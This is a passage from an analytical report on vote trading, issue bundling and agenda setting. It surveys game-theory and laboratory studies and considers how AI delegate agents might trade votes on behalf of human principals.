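Vote trades can also cycle endlessly in larger groups. In another of Casella and Palfrey's examples, seven voters face four bills. Each of the first four voters gains 2 from a different bill and loses 1 from each of the other three, while the last three voters like all the bills. Every bill passes by four votes to three, and the first four voters get −1 each. By trading votes among themselves, they can defeat all four bills and get 0 each. Two of them can then trade their votes back to revive their own two bills, which gives them 1 each and their former partners −2 each. The former partners then do the same, so all four bills pass again and the first four voters return to −1 each.

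Nobody here breaks a promise. Each trade is final, but the traders can still make new ones. To hold the four together, a contract would have to rule out later deals between any two of them, which is a stronger commitment than code that only carries out each trade can provide.

### Missing the Condorcet winner

With only three voters or only two bills, trading always ends at the Condorcet winner if there is one. Casella and Palfrey use an example with five voters and three bills to show that this isn't true in general. The first three rows of the table give the value of each bill to each voter, and the remaining rows show the trades.

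| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill A | 4 | −7 | 1 | −1 | 4 |
| Bill B | 1 | 1 | −4 | 4 | −1 |
| Bill C | −3 | 4 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| No trades: all three pass | 2 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 5 |
| Voters 2 and 3 trade: only C passes | −3 | 4 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| Voters 4 and 5 trade: all three pass | 2 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 5 |
| Voters 1 and 3 trade: only A passes | 4 | −7 | 1 | −1 | 4 |

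Passing all three bills is the Condorcet winner. Voter 2 starts trading to defeat A and succeeds, but other voters' later trades reverse the result. Trading stops with A as the only bill that passes, which is the worst of the eight possible outcomes for voter 2. Voters 2, 4 and 5 would all prefer the starting outcome. They are a majority of the voters, but they can't restore it because voter 3 now holds three of the five votes on B and can defeat it alone.

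So Tullock's first claim is wrong as a general rule, at least in this model. His second is slightly better supported, because trading can stop even when majority preferences cycle. But it stops because votes have changed hands, and a majority may still prefer another outcome.

Casella and Palfrey also had people make the trades in a laboratory experiment. According to Casella and Macé, more than two-thirds of the final vote allocations were stable. On average, people acquired and gave up votes in the directions the theory predicted. Individual trades fitted the theory less well, since many involved votes that weren't pivotal and changed nobody's payoff. Participants tended to collect votes on the bills they cared about most, perhaps to protect themselves against later trades by others.

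### Agents that look further ahead

Voter 2 would probably not have started trading if they had known they would end at −7. One might expect voters who can see where a sequence of trades leads to get better results. Casella and Macé describe a version of the theory with such *farsighted* voters, who judge a trade by the final outcome of the whole sequence and will accept a temporary loss if that outcome is better.

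Foresight makes matters worse in two ways. First, farsighted voters may be unable to reach a stable allocation. Suppose one pair could gain from a trade if it lasted, but another pair would respond with a trade that restored the original result. The starting point isn't stable, because the first pair is tempted to trade. But nobody has a reason to go through both trades, because they would end up with the result they already had.

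Second, farsighted trading can never end at the Condorcet winner. If a Condorcet winner exists, it is the outcome the voters started with, and farsighted voters would not make a series of trades that leads back to it. So if they trade, they end with an outcome that a majority likes less than the one they started with.

Casella and Macé call this degree of foresight extremely demanding and unlikely in practice, and the laboratory data clearly rejected it. They add that a different definition of foresight might lead to different conclusions. Delegate agents could probably come closer to the demanding version than people do, at least in small committees. Three voters and six bills allow a million distributions of the ballots, which a computer can search easily, but with five voters there are about four trillion. An agent would also have to know what every other principal wants, which the other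 agents may have good reasons to hide. Agents seem more likely to look only a few steps further ahead than people, which neither version of the theory covers.

### When the same legislators keep meeting

All the trading so far leads up to a single round of voting. A chapter of *Strategic Behaviour in Political Bargaining* (Godo Luque, 2025), written with Vincent Anesi, studies a legislature that meets repeatedly. A policy stays in force until enough members vote to replace it. Members' preferences are private and change over time. Members can talk to one another, but they have no money to trade and cannot make binding commitments.

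Members who care enough about the future can still sustain efficient agreements, because anyone who fails to support the agreed policy can expect slightly worse policies from then on. Future policy serves the purpose that money serves in an ordinary contract. Godo Luque presents this as a solution to the paradox of vote trading. In the three-voter example, a similar arrangement would keep all six bills passing year after year, because a pair that made a side deal would face worse outcomes later. The comparison is loose, because members in the model punish one another by adjusting policies by small amounts, which yes-or-no bills don't allow.

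Under the theorem, many other agreements can also last. It covers any rule for choosing policy that always picks the one with the highest total benefit *among the policies that the rule ever picks*. A rule that picks the same policy every time qualifies, however bad the policy is. Patient members could therefore keep a policy that suits two of them and exploits the third for as long as they could keep an efficient one.

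This weakens the earlier argument that a lasting coalition probably needs binding commitments. Patience and repeated meetings might be enough, and agents that deal with one another for years on behalf of the same principals could have both. But Godo Luque proves only that such arrangements can hold once everyone expects them to. With so many possible arrangements, the theorem gives no reason to expect members to settle on any particular one.

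### What losers gain from instability

Miller defended cycles in his 1983 article because they give losers a reason to keep taking part. The losers may win next time on the same issue. When he restated the argument in 1992, he added that cycles become more likely as the number of issues grows and as the issues cross-cut more.

A simple proof in the 1992 paper supports part of this. If a voter were on the losing side of every possible pairwise vote, majority preference would be the exact reverse of that voter's ranking. One person's ranking can't be cyclic, so majority preference couldn't be either. Therefore, whenever there is a cycle, every voter is on the winning side of at least one comparison. In Riker and Brams's example, the first trade hurts voter 1, but voter 1 belongs to both of the majorities that would reverse it.

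Mackie (2009), in *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory*, objects to Miller that if cycles can carry a legislature to any outcome, results are arbitrary and often go against what most people want, which would cause more discontent than the hope of winning relieves. If outcomes instead stay near the political centre, as Miller suggested they would when voters act strategically, a minority with extreme views has little chance of ever getting its way. Mackie also argues that cycles are absent or trivial among the preferences of large electorates, and that governments change hands for other reasons, such as recessions, failed policies and incompetence.

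Mackie's objection is persuasive for issues on which opinions cluster around a middle position, but less so for the packages this report is about. Mackie accepts that theory predicts instability when the only question is how to divide a fixed sum, although he notes that some legislatures settle such questions by giving everyone a share. Bargains over roads, harbours and irrigation are closer to dividing a sum than to choosing a point between left and right.

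A coalition that stopped the cycle would therefore harm the people outside it beyond what they lost in the original deal. Voter 1, stuck at −8 with nothing to offer either ally, has no reason to keep taking part except the hope that the others' preferences will change. An agreement that bound the allies for long enough would remove even that hope, because they would not be free to act on new preferences.

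## Packages of minority positions, and who designs them

A package can overturn majorities without any exchange of votes, which gives a good deal of power to whoever decides what goes into it.

### Downs's coalition of minorities

In 1957 Anthony Downs described how such a package could win an election. Two parties compete over several yes-or-no issues, and the governing party announces its positions first. If it takes the majority side on every issue, the opposition can still win by taking the minority side on every issue, provided that most voters are in the minority on at least one issue and care more about that than about the issues on which they agree with the majority. If the governing party instead takes the minority side on any issue, the opposition can win by taking the majority side on that issue and matching the rest of its platform.

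Downs allowed an exception for a "passionate majority", according to Dominic Ricottone's wiki notes on *An Economic Theory of Democracy*. Such a majority feels strongly enough about its position to get its way whatever the parties try. Downs thought voters in practice mostly agreed about which issues were important and what to do about them, so the two parties would end up with much the same policies.

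Large majorities are also hard to overturn. In the cross-cutting district of 100 voters, where both majorities were 60 per cent, the minority package needed 35 of the 48 voters who win one question and lose the other. By Miller's formula, if both majorities were 70 per cent, the package would need all 42 of these mixed voters. If both were above about 71 per cent, the package could not win, because more than half the voters would win both questions.

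### Winning without strong feelings

With three or more issues, a package of minority positions can win even if each voter cares equally about every issue. Jones, Chervenak and Christakis (2023), in *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas*, give an example that comes close, in which each of five voters gains or loses 1 if an issue passes.

| | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Balance | Vote on the package |
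|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +3 | For |
| Voter 2 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | For |
| Voter 3 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | For |
| Voter 4 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | Against |
| Voter 5 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 | Against |
| Supporters | 4 | 2 | 2 | | 3 |

The package passes by three votes to two, although majorities oppose issues 2 and 3. Jones and colleagues use two measures to judge such a result. The *utility score* is the sum of everyone's gains and losses, with the sign reversed if the package fails, divided by the number of voters times the number of issues. Here it is (8 − 7)/15, or 1/15, so the group gains slightly. The *issue score* is the number of issues on which the package gives the same result as separate majority votes, minus the number on which it doesn't, divided by the total number of issues. Here it is (1 − 2)/3, or −1/3, because the package goes against the majority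 on two of the three issues.

If voters 1 and 4 turned against issue 1, each issue would have two supporters and three opponents. Voters 1, 2 and 3 would still pass the whole package, because each would like two of its three parts. The utility score would fall to −1/5. This is an example of the Ostrogorski paradox, in which a party can win an election even though most voters reject its position on every issue. The political scientists Douglas Rae and Hans Daudt named it in 1976 after Moisei Ostrogorski, an early critic of political parties.

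The paradox depends on how the objections are spread among the voters. Six of the nine belong to voters 4 and 5, who can still cast only one vote each against the package. People who gerrymander, drawing electoral districts to favour one party, use the same arithmetic when they pack the other party's supporters into a few districts.

This seldom happens by accident. In *On the Probability of the Ostrogorski Paradox*, Gehrlein and Merlin (2020) find that the strict form of the paradox cannot occur with two issues. With three issues and a large electorate, its probability stays below 2 per cent, and with four it is nearly zero.

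### Random bundles and hostile ones

Jones and colleagues find that bundles put together at random do a little good on average. In their simplest model, a coin flip decides each voter's view of each issue. With 101 voters and 101 issues, the winning side in a vote on the whole bundle outnumbers the losing side by about eight people on average. Each of those eight gets their way on about eight more issues than they lose. The other voters' gains and losses cancel out, which leaves a total gain of about 64 out of a possible 10,201.

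For *n* voters and *m* issues, the average utility score is approximately 2/(π√(*nm*)). Separate votes would do much better. On each of the 101 issues, the winning side would have about eight more supporters than the losing side, for a total gain of about 800. Dividing the bundle at random into *k* smaller ones achieves part of this improvement, multiplying the average gain by roughly √*k*.

We can learn little from these averages about a bundle that someone has designed. Jones and colleagues imagine an agenda setter who has no vote, knows every voter's preferences and wants the minority side to win on every issue. In one of their examples, seven voters face nine issues, seven of which have majority support. Each voter supports exactly four of the nine, so all seven reject the bundle, and the seven popular measures fail with it. Even a lopsided vote on a bundle is therefore poor evidence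 of how much support each part has. If only 3 of 21 voters support a bundle of 15 issues, all 15 might still have majority support.

Jones and colleagues built that example by hand, but their simulations suggest that a setter can do almost as well with ordinary preferences. When preferences were assigned by coin flip, the setter could nearly always divide the issues into bundles that defeated the majority on more than two-thirds of them. In the most extreme case, the setter won on 12 of 13 issues.

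### Eleven issues and a thousand committees

To try this on real opinions, Jones and colleagues used the American National Election Studies survey from after the 2020 election. They chose eleven issues, including immigration, greenhouse gas rules, a ban on assault-style weapons and a universal basic income, and dropped four others on which people agreed most. They also dropped every respondent who was neutral on any of the eleven, which left 844 of 8,280. From these they drew 1,000 committees of 31 members, each with 10 Democrats, 10 Republicans and 11 others, and had a computer search for the bundles that suited the hostile setter best.

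The setter could defeat the majority on most issues in every committee, usually on seven or eight of the eleven. In the worst case, the setter won on every issue except free trade agreements by sorting the issues into three bundles that the committee rejected.

So American opinion gives a designer many opportunities to build winning packages of minority positions, even though much of it follows party lines. The test is less informative about how often designers succeed. People with a firm view on all eleven issues are unusual. Jones and colleagues also dropped the four issues with the most agreement, which removed the majorities that are hardest to overturn. The committees overlapped heavily because only 130 Republicans were left to fill ten seats in each. The setter knew everyone's views exactly and faced no amendments or rival proposals.

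Jones and colleagues show that a high proportion of existing law could lack majority support if legislators voted on its parts separately, but their evidence does not justify their conclusion that it would. Their random bundles mostly agree with the majority, and they did not measure how closely real bills resemble bundles that mostly oppose it.

### Why cross-cutting preferences help the designer

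A designer can do much less in a district where cleavages reinforce one another. If the same 60 people agree about everything, the designer can still attach an unpopular measure to popular ones, but those people decide every vote and reject any bundle that contains more they dislike than like. If they care equally about all the issues, fewer than half of the issues can go against them. The setter in the survey test got the minority position through on seven or eight of eleven issues because a different group of people made up the majority on each issue, and enough of them would accept the bundle for its other measures.

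A designer can pass a package of two minority positions most easily when people who win one question tend to lose the other, a point Miller takes up from the political scientist Tse-min Lin. In the most extreme version of the 60–40 district, 20 voters win both questions, 80 win one and nobody loses both. The package then needs 51 of the 80 mixed voters, or 64 per cent, compared with 73 per cent under perfect cross-cutting.

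### When some issues matter more than others

To remove any reason for trading votes, Jones and colleagues assume that every voter cares equally about every issue. They leave open how trading and bundling would interact. If a voter cares more about some issues than others, a designer can use one item to win that voter's support for many others. Jones and Christakis (2025) illustrate this in *Why Trump's 'One Big Beautiful Bill' Is Bad for Democracy*, a newspaper essay about Donald Trump's plan to combine immigration, energy and tax measures. In their example, a senator who opposes immigration votes for more work visas because the same bill cuts taxes.

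The issue score is also a less reliable guide when voters care more about some issues than others. In the earlier example of three farmers, every road repair failed on its own, but repairing all three roads made every farmer better off. A package that overrides several majorities may therefore be good. The harm is much clearer when a package leaves every voter worse off.

### Slicing policies to pass them all

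Câmara and Eguia (2017), in *Slicing and Bundling*, show that an agenda setter can pass policies that only a minority supports, even when the voters understand what is happening. In their example, the setter has no vote and wants to pass three policies, on education, gun control and taxes. Voter 1 gains 3 from the education policy, voter 2 gains 3 from gun control and voter 3 gains 3 from the tax policy. Each voter loses 2 from each of the other two policies. Half a policy has half the effect.

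Each of the three policies fails two to one when voted on separately. A single bill containing all three would give each voter a net payoff of −1, so everyone would reject it. The setter could pass two policies by bundling them, but would have no other policy to bundle with the third. Cutting every policy in half lets the setter pass all three.

| Bill | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Who votes for it |
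|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of education, half of gun control | +0.5 | +0.5 | −2 | Voters 1 and 2 |
| Half of education, half of taxes | +0.5 | −2 | +0.5 | Voters 1 and 3 |
| Half of gun control, half of taxes | −2 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Voters 2 and 3 |
| All three bills together | −1 | −1 | −1 | – |

Together, the three bills enact the package that everyone would have rejected. The voters know the whole agenda and one another's preferences, but this doesn't help them. When the last bill comes up, voters 2 and 3 gain by passing it whatever happened earlier, and the same reasoning applies to the earlier bills. All three voters would do better if they agreed to reject everything, but any two of them could gain by breaking the agreement on one bill. More intelligent agents would face the same temptation. In this example, a binding commitment to vote no would protect the voters.

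Câmara and Eguia also prove a more general result for majority rule. If the setter can pass something but not the whole platform at once, the setter's best agenda leaves a majority of voters no better off than if nothing had passed. If a majority did gain, the setter could add more of what those voters dislike and still pass the bills.

### Who writes the package

A package that its members bargained for may look the same on a ballot as one that a designer offered. The difference is how people arrived at the terms. When two farmers agree to repair each other's roads, each can refuse any term, so the deal has to benefit both of them, though it may hurt a third farmer. Riker and Brams showed that a series of such deals can still hurt everyone.

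Voters who face a designed package can only accept or reject it as a whole. Casella and Macé point out that the designer can add an item that every voter slightly dislikes, as long as enough of them still gain from the rest. Nobody trading votes would have asked for that item. Party platforms are also designed packages, and some last for decades.

An AI agent platform could work either way. If delegate agents send one another offers and can reject or amend any term, the platform resembles the farmers' township. If the agents instead report their principals' preferences to a central program that computes packages and sends them back for approval, whoever runs the program is an agenda setter and would have nearly all the information the hostile setter needs. With thousands of people and many issues, central computation is probably more practical, because exchanging offers among so many agents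 would take far longer.

An operator could do harm without being hostile. Câmara and Eguia's agenda setter only wants to pass as much as possible, and an operator who earned a fee on every completed deal would have much the same aim. Careless control of the agenda can also do damage. In Ali's bargaining games, the proposer usually left off the ballot plans that would have helped everyone.

### Voting on the parts separately

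Jones and colleagues recommend that anyone who has collected everyone's preferences on every issue use them to decide each issue separately. Many legislatures have a procedure called *division of the question*, which splits a motion into parts so that members can vote on each. Dividing the question would fully protect Câmara and Eguia's three voters, since all three policies would fail. It would also take less effort with delegate agents. People bundle issues partly to save time, but an agent could cast a thousand votes almost as easily as one.

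Citizens' initiatives, which let the public propose a law and vote on it directly, offer a similar remedy for elections. In *Issue Unbundling via Citizens' Initiatives*, Besley and Coate (2008) explain that policy on an issue can depart from majority opinion because each voter has only one vote for a candidate who will decide many issues. An initiative lets voters decide one issue separately, which can bring policy closer to what the majority wants, though Besley and Coate attach important caveats.

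Dividing a bundle only partly can make matters worse. In another example from Jones and colleagues, 13 voters face 21 issues, of which 11 are popular and 10 are not. If someone sorts them into a bundle of the popular issues and a bundle of the unpopular ones, the first gets 2 votes and the second gets 10. Milder failures are fairly common. When Jones and colleagues split random bundles in two, both halves reversed the original result in roughly 3 to 9 per cent of cases.

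Câmara and Eguia suggest the opposite safeguard, a limit of one bill per agenda. They prove, only for voters who rank the policies in the same order, that this limit never hurts any voter and that all voters do at least as well under unanimity as under any other voting rule. The three voters in their own example don't rank the policies in the same order. With one bill, the setter could offer them all of the education policy, all of gun control and half of the tax policy. Voters 1 and 2 would break even and, in the model, let the bill pass. Voter 3 would lose 2.5 instead of 1. Unanimity would still protect all three, because every possible bill makes at least one of them worse off.

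Separate votes can also do harm, as they would have by blocking the repair of all three farmers' roads. Casella and Macé describe an opposite case from Kadane, in which separate votes pass measures that a single package would defeat. Suppose each of three measures gives 1 to two voters and takes 3 from the third, with a different voter losing each time. All three measures pass if voted on separately, leaving each voter with a net loss of 1, but nobody would vote for them as a single package.

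Separate votes don't guarantee that most people get their way on most issues either. In the Ostrogorski example, they would defeat all three proposals, and voters 1, 2 and 3 would each be on the losing side of two. Theorists call this Anscombe's paradox, after the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe.

When preferences are not separable, the results may be incompatible. A legislature might vote to hire more teachers and then reject the tax that would pay them. Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker (1998), in *The Paradox of Multiple Elections*, show that the winning combination can be one that no voter chose. If three voters choose yes-yes-no, yes-no-yes and no-yes-yes, separate majority votes produce yes-yes-yes.

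Division of the question breaks up a designer's bundle, but it doesn't stop voters from making promises to one another. This further limit matters more for the conjecture about lasting coalitions. The coastal owners and inland tenants could trade irrigation for rents without a joint motion. If their agents could bind them to vote as agreed on each question, they could pass the same package one part at a time.

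## A simulation and a laboratory test of more complex deals

Riker and Brams chose the payoffs in their example so that trading would hurt everyone. With other payoffs, trading would help everyone, so hand-built examples can't show what vote trading does on average. *Logrolling affects the relative performance of alternative q-majority rules* (Charroin and Vanberg, 2024) simulated trading on thousands of random payoff tables, then had people make deals in a laboratory. It also varied how many issues one deal could cover, a number that capable agents could probably increase.

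### Three projects, two voting rules

Charroin and Vanberg use a committee of three voters that must accept or reject three projects to illustrate the problem. The first three rows of the table show how much each project is worth to each voter if it passes, and the other rows show the results.

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | −4 | −4 | 2 | −6 |
| Project B | 5 | −2 | −1 | 2 |
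| Project C | −4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Majority rule, no trading: C passes | −4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Majority rule, voters 1 and 3 trade: all pass | −3 | −2 | 4 | −1 |
| Unanimity, no trading: nothing passes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unanimity, all three agree: B and C pass | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

Under majority rule, voter 1 supports project A in return for voter 3's support for project B. Each gains 1, and voter 2 loses 6. The trade passes B, a worthwhile project that would otherwise fail, but it also passes A, and the group's net loss from A is three times its net gain from B. Passing B and C without A would be best for the group. Voter 1 can't arrange that, because voter 1 can offer only a vote for A in return for a vote for B.

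Under unanimity, voter 2 would veto project A, so voters 1 and 3 can't make their trade. All three can instead agree to pass B and C, which leaves each of them better off. Trading lowers the total from 3 to −1 under majority rule and raises it from 0 to 5 under unanimity.

In this model, no deal under unanimity can hurt an outsider, and Charroin and Vanberg cite Uslaner and Davis for this point. But Uslaner and Davis also extended the paradox of vote trading to unanimity, so this protection may depend on how the trading works.

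### How the simulation makes deals

The simulation caps the number of projects in one deal at K. (This is not the K in Buchanan and Tullock's theory of voting thresholds.) For each payoff table, a program goes through five steps.

1. It works out which projects would pass under sincere voting.
2. It takes every set of two or more projects, up to the cap, and calculates what each voter would gain or lose if all the results in that set changed.
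3. The voters who would gain form a coalition. If they have enough votes to change every result in the set while everyone else votes sincerely, the program lists the set as a possible deal.
4. It deletes any deal that contains a smaller deal.
5. The voters take turns. Each picks the remaining deal that benefits them most, and the committee votes on those projects at once. Other deals that include any of those projects drop out. When no deals remain, sincere voting decides the rest.

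With K = 1 there is no trading. K = 2 allows a simple swap, and K = 6, the highest value, allows deals such as "we will support A and B and oppose C if you support D and oppose E and F". The program repeats the process for every order of turns and averages the results. Its voters know one another's preferences, consider only the current deal and cannot break promises.

Charroin and Vanberg ran this on 10,000 random payoff tables for each combination of group size (three or five voters) and number of projects (between 3 and 18). They drew each payoff independently, with all values between −2 and 2 equally likely. On average, the voters' divisions are therefore fully cross-cutting, which is when trading should flourish according to the conjecture.

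Without trading, majority rule is the best threshold for such payoffs. Unanimity rejects too many projects, since three voters all like a given project only one time in eight. If a project needs q of N votes, its expected payoff relative to unanimity is q/N times the number of different groups of q voters that can be drawn from the N. Majority rule does twice as well as unanimity with three voters (2/3 × 3) and six times as well with five (3/5 × 10). The scores below are also relative to unanimity without trading, which scores 1.

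| Voters | Projects | Majority, no trading | Majority, trading | Unanimity, trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1.84 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 18 | 2 | 1.52 | 1.87 |
| 5 | 9 | 6 | 3.75 | 3.73 |
| 5 | 18 | 6 | 2.98 | 4.84 |

Trading hurts majority rule and helps unanimity, and both effects grow with the number of projects. Unanimity does better than majority rule with nine or more projects when there are three voters, and with twelve or more when there are five. With 18 projects, trading destroys about a quarter of the value of majority rule for three voters and half for five.

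Majority rule without trading still has the highest score in every row. Passing exactly the projects with a positive total would give average scores of about 2.17 for three voters and 6.66 for five, and sincere majority voting comes within a tenth of both. So the results favour a higher threshold only where nobody can stop the trading. They also overstate how well unanimity works, because the simulated voters accept any deal that benefits them, whereas Buchanan and Tullock worried about unanimity mainly because real voters hold out for more.

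### Does it matter how large a deal can be?

Scores changed when Charroin and Vanberg raised K from 1 to 2 and again from 2 to 3, but very little after that. People can already manage deals over two or three issues. If the result holds more widely, agents would change little just by negotiating deals over six issues. They would have a larger effect by increasing the number of issues open to trade, which made a large difference in the simulation. A platform that let people trade votes on roads, rents and schools together would have that effect even if every deal were a simple swap.

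But this is weak evidence about very large packages, because the program's fourth step removes most of them. Suppose voters 1 and 3 can trade on projects A and B, and voters 1 and 2 can trade on D and E. A package of all four projects contains both trades, so the program deletes it. The program keeps a six-project deal only if no smaller set of its projects would work as a deal. The flat scores after K = 3 therefore mean that traders seldom need a large deal to get what they want, but they don't show how much harm a large package would do if someone put it together anyway.

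Charroin and Vanberg had a good reason for this step. Without it, a proposer could take a deal that others already supported and add a project for personal benefit, much as Câmara and Eguia's agenda setter does. But the conjecture is about packages that join many workable trades, and the simulation excludes such packages by design. The simulation also cannot show whether a coalition would last, because voters find new partners for each deal and never reopen a project after voting on it.

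The committees are also very small. With three voters, one changed vote often changes a result. In an electorate of thousands, a deal might have to cover many issues to attract enough people, so raising K well beyond 3 could still matter.

### Which deals people made

According to Charroin and Vanberg, McKelvey and Ordeshook tested Riker and Brams's paradox of vote trading in the laboratory in 1980. They found that the predicted losses occurred, but much less when people could talk freely than when they traded ballots.

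For their own experiment, Charroin and Vanberg recruited 144 people at Heidelberg University. Participants voted in groups of three on three projects in each of 18 rounds, half of them by majority rule and half by unanimity. Everyone could see all the payoffs and one another's current votes. They had three minutes to chat and could change a vote until they confirmed it, so no promise was binding. The groups changed after every round, which left people little reason to protect a reputation. Participants earned about €21 on average.

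The table shows how often groups struck the deals that the simulation's program would have made.

| Rule | Kind of deal | Share struck |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | Passes two projects that would have failed | 36% |
| Majority | Passes one project and blocks another | 28% |
| Majority | Raises the group's total | about 45% |
| Majority | Lowers the group's total | about 22% |
| Unanimity | Two voters vote against their preferences | 74% |
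| Unanimity | Three voters vote against their preferences | 55% |
| Unanimity | Covers two projects | 67% |
| Unanimity | Covers three projects | 23% |

People in the laboratory made fewer complex deals and fewer harmful ones, so trading did less damage than in the simulation. Under majority rule, projects that brought the group a net loss passed 36 per cent of the time, compared with a predicted 67 per cent. Projects that brought a net benefit passed 77 per cent of the time, close to the predicted 81 per cent.

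Self-interest explains the gap between 45 and 22 per cent about as well as Charroin and Vanberg's suggestion that people were reluctant to hurt the third member. The two partners together gained between 15 and 21 points in the deals that raised the group's total, but only 6 to 12 in all but one of the deals that lowered it. In a regression that controlled for the partners' gains, a deal's effect on the group made no clear difference to whether people struck it. In the summary of a later version, *Logrolling affects the relative performance of majority and unanimity rule*, Charroin and Vanberg (2026) limit their claim about reluctance to deals with large losses for outsiders.

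The evidence on complexity has a similar weakness. Only one game and its variant required a three-project deal, and that deal also offered the smallest total gain of any deal under unanimity. The numbers of projects and voters no longer had a statistically significant effect once the regression included the size of the gain.

Some deals failed because people broke their word. In one game under unanimity, the deal required two voters each to support a project they disliked. The first did so in 67 per cent of groups and the second in 58 per cent, but both did so in only half. One participant wrote, "There are some sharks here", and the chat logs and last-second vote changes suggest that some people waited for a partner to confirm and then backed out.

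Neither voting rule was better overall. Groups that voted by majority reached the highest possible total more often, sometimes at one member's expense. Groups that needed unanimity more often found a result that left everyone better off, but they passed nothing in 24 per cent of cases.

### Would agents hold back?

All the participants were human, so the following claims about agents are inferences. Complexity should be the easiest limit for agents to overcome. Eighteen projects contain about 31,000 sets of two to six projects, and the simulation's program already searches them all. An agent that can run such a program may be able to handle a three-project deal as easily as a two-project one. The student legislature described later gives better evidence of how well agents trade in practice.

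Agents would probably also take the small gains that people passed up. People may not think a deal worth 3 points to each partner justifies three minutes of bargaining with strangers, but an agent that can bargain with almost no time or effort has no reason to ignore it. In the experiment, these small-gain deals were mostly the ones that hurt the group. If people avoided them because the gains were small, rather than out of concern for the third member, easier bargaining alone would remove much of that member's protection. Enforceable promises would remove more of it, because every broken promise under majority rule in the experiment spared someone a loss.

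It is harder to predict whether agents would have scruples about hurting others. When interests conflicted in Ali's majority-rule games, every offer that GPT-4.1 passed hurt one of the groups. With the same ballots, all these offers would have failed under a rule requiring three yes votes. But Ali had instructed the model to get the most for its own group, so the result may reflect obedience more than indifference to others. A principal could tell an agent to refuse deals that hurt outsiders. But a principal who did so alone would still bear the losses from other people's deals, just as the last Kantian farmer pays for other people's roads.

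*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on bargaining without votes. In groups of three, 243 people traded coloured chips without knowing what the chips were worth to the others. In one game an AI model recommended each move, in another it commented on moves people had planned, and in a third it could play for them. The model's offers created more value than people's own in all three games. Yet groups gained significantly only when they could hand over control, because otherwise people altered or ignored the advice. Zhu and colleagues attribute this partly to risk aversion and social norms.

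Handing over control to the AI even helped players who didn't use it, raising their gains by 21.6 per cent. But a trade in votes can directly harm a third player, which a trade in chips doesn't do. The caution that led players to miss good chip trades might protect outsiders in a committee, so delegation could hurt them there. Many people may also prefer to keep that caution. When asked which kind of help they liked best, 44 per cent chose the adviser and only 19 per cent chose the delegate.

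### Trading with strangers

In both the simulation and the laboratory, voters knew exactly what everyone else wanted. *Equilibria and Group Welfare in Vote Trading Systems* (Jones, 2024) assumes much less knowledge. Two members of a committee, usually of 11, may exchange a vote on one issue for a vote on another. They know how opinions are distributed in general, but not what their partner thinks or even whether the partner disagrees with them.

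Riker and Brams's rule about pivotal votes still applies, but these traders can only estimate the odds. Let u₁ be how much the voter cares about the issue on which they receive a vote and u₂ how much they care about the one they give up. The expected gain is

2u₁p₁ − 2u₂p₂,

where p₁ is the probability that the partner disagrees on the first issue and has the pivotal vote there. Likewise, p₂ is the probability that the two disagree on the second issue and the voter is giving up the pivotal vote. The 2 appears because a changed result turns a loss of u into a gain of u, or the reverse.

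Both probabilities depend on which trades other people offer, so Jones looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing only their own strategy. If every combination of opinions is as common as its opposite, one simple equilibrium is for everyone to offer a vote on the issue they care less about for a vote on the one they care more about. In less balanced groups, some voters would gain from trading in either direction and others would gain from neither. Nobody trading is also always an equilibrium, because an offer is worthless if no one will accept it.

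These trades usually harm the group. Suppose that each voter's value for each issue is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1. A traded vote can change a result only if the nine other members split five to four, and the change always makes the five lose. Voters care about an issue by 0.5 on average, so the nine lose a net 0.5 each time. The trade might change either issue, with equal probability. Adding the two cases, and leaving out the common factor of 2, gives the following balance:

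- The voter gains u₁ − u₂.
- The partner gains ⅓ on average.
- The other nine lose 1.

The trade therefore helps the group only if u₁ exceeds u₂ by more than ⅔, which is true of one trade in nine. Each trader gains ⅓ on average, so the two gain ⅔ together, while the others lose 1.

Whether trades help the group depends heavily on how strongly voters feel. When most voters are nearly indifferent, about a quarter of trades help, because overruling a majority does little harm. When most feel strongly about both issues, no trade helps. Jones finds the best results when about half the voters strongly oppose each issue and the other half mildly favour it. About 95 per cent of trades then help, because they let the people who care most win more often. This case is close to the intense minority that Buchanan and Tullock had in mind. The benefit shrinks, however, if everyone can trade at once.

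Jones tested vote trading on real opinions, using people's views on government regulation and on government action against inequality from the 2020 American National Election Studies survey. About 38.5 per cent of trades would have helped the group. Jones concludes that a trade between two such voters would probably do harm. That seems right for a typical trade, but the percentage doesn't show the total effect, because a few very good trades could outweigh many slightly bad ones. The two issues are also closely related, so the test is weak evidence about trades across unrelated divisions.

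The trades that help the group most also benefit the traders most, which Jones calls a "ray of hope." The group would do better if voters traded only when they had a lot to gain. The effort of arranging a trade probably has this effect now, since few people would go to the trouble for a small gain. Agents that made trading almost effortless would mainly add small-gain trades, which are the most likely to do harm.

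### Reasons to misstate intensity

Delegate agents would fall between these two models, because they could ask one another what their principals want but couldn't be sure the answers were true. Jones points out that voters have a reason to exaggerate how much they care about every issue, and to lie about their preferences to look like better trading partners.

Lying about which side one is on can be more profitable than exaggerating. In the cross-cutting district of 100 voters, 11 coastal owners agreed to vote for irrigation if 11 inland tenants voted against the rent cap. Suppose 11 inland *owners* pose as tenants and accept the offer. They already meant to vote against the cap, so they give up nothing. Irrigation wins by 51 to 49, but the cap still passes by 60 to 40. The coastal owners lose their harbour and get nothing in return. Code that enforces promises about votes would not detect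 this fraud, because everyone votes as promised and the inland owners lie only about being tenants, which makes their promise seem valuable.

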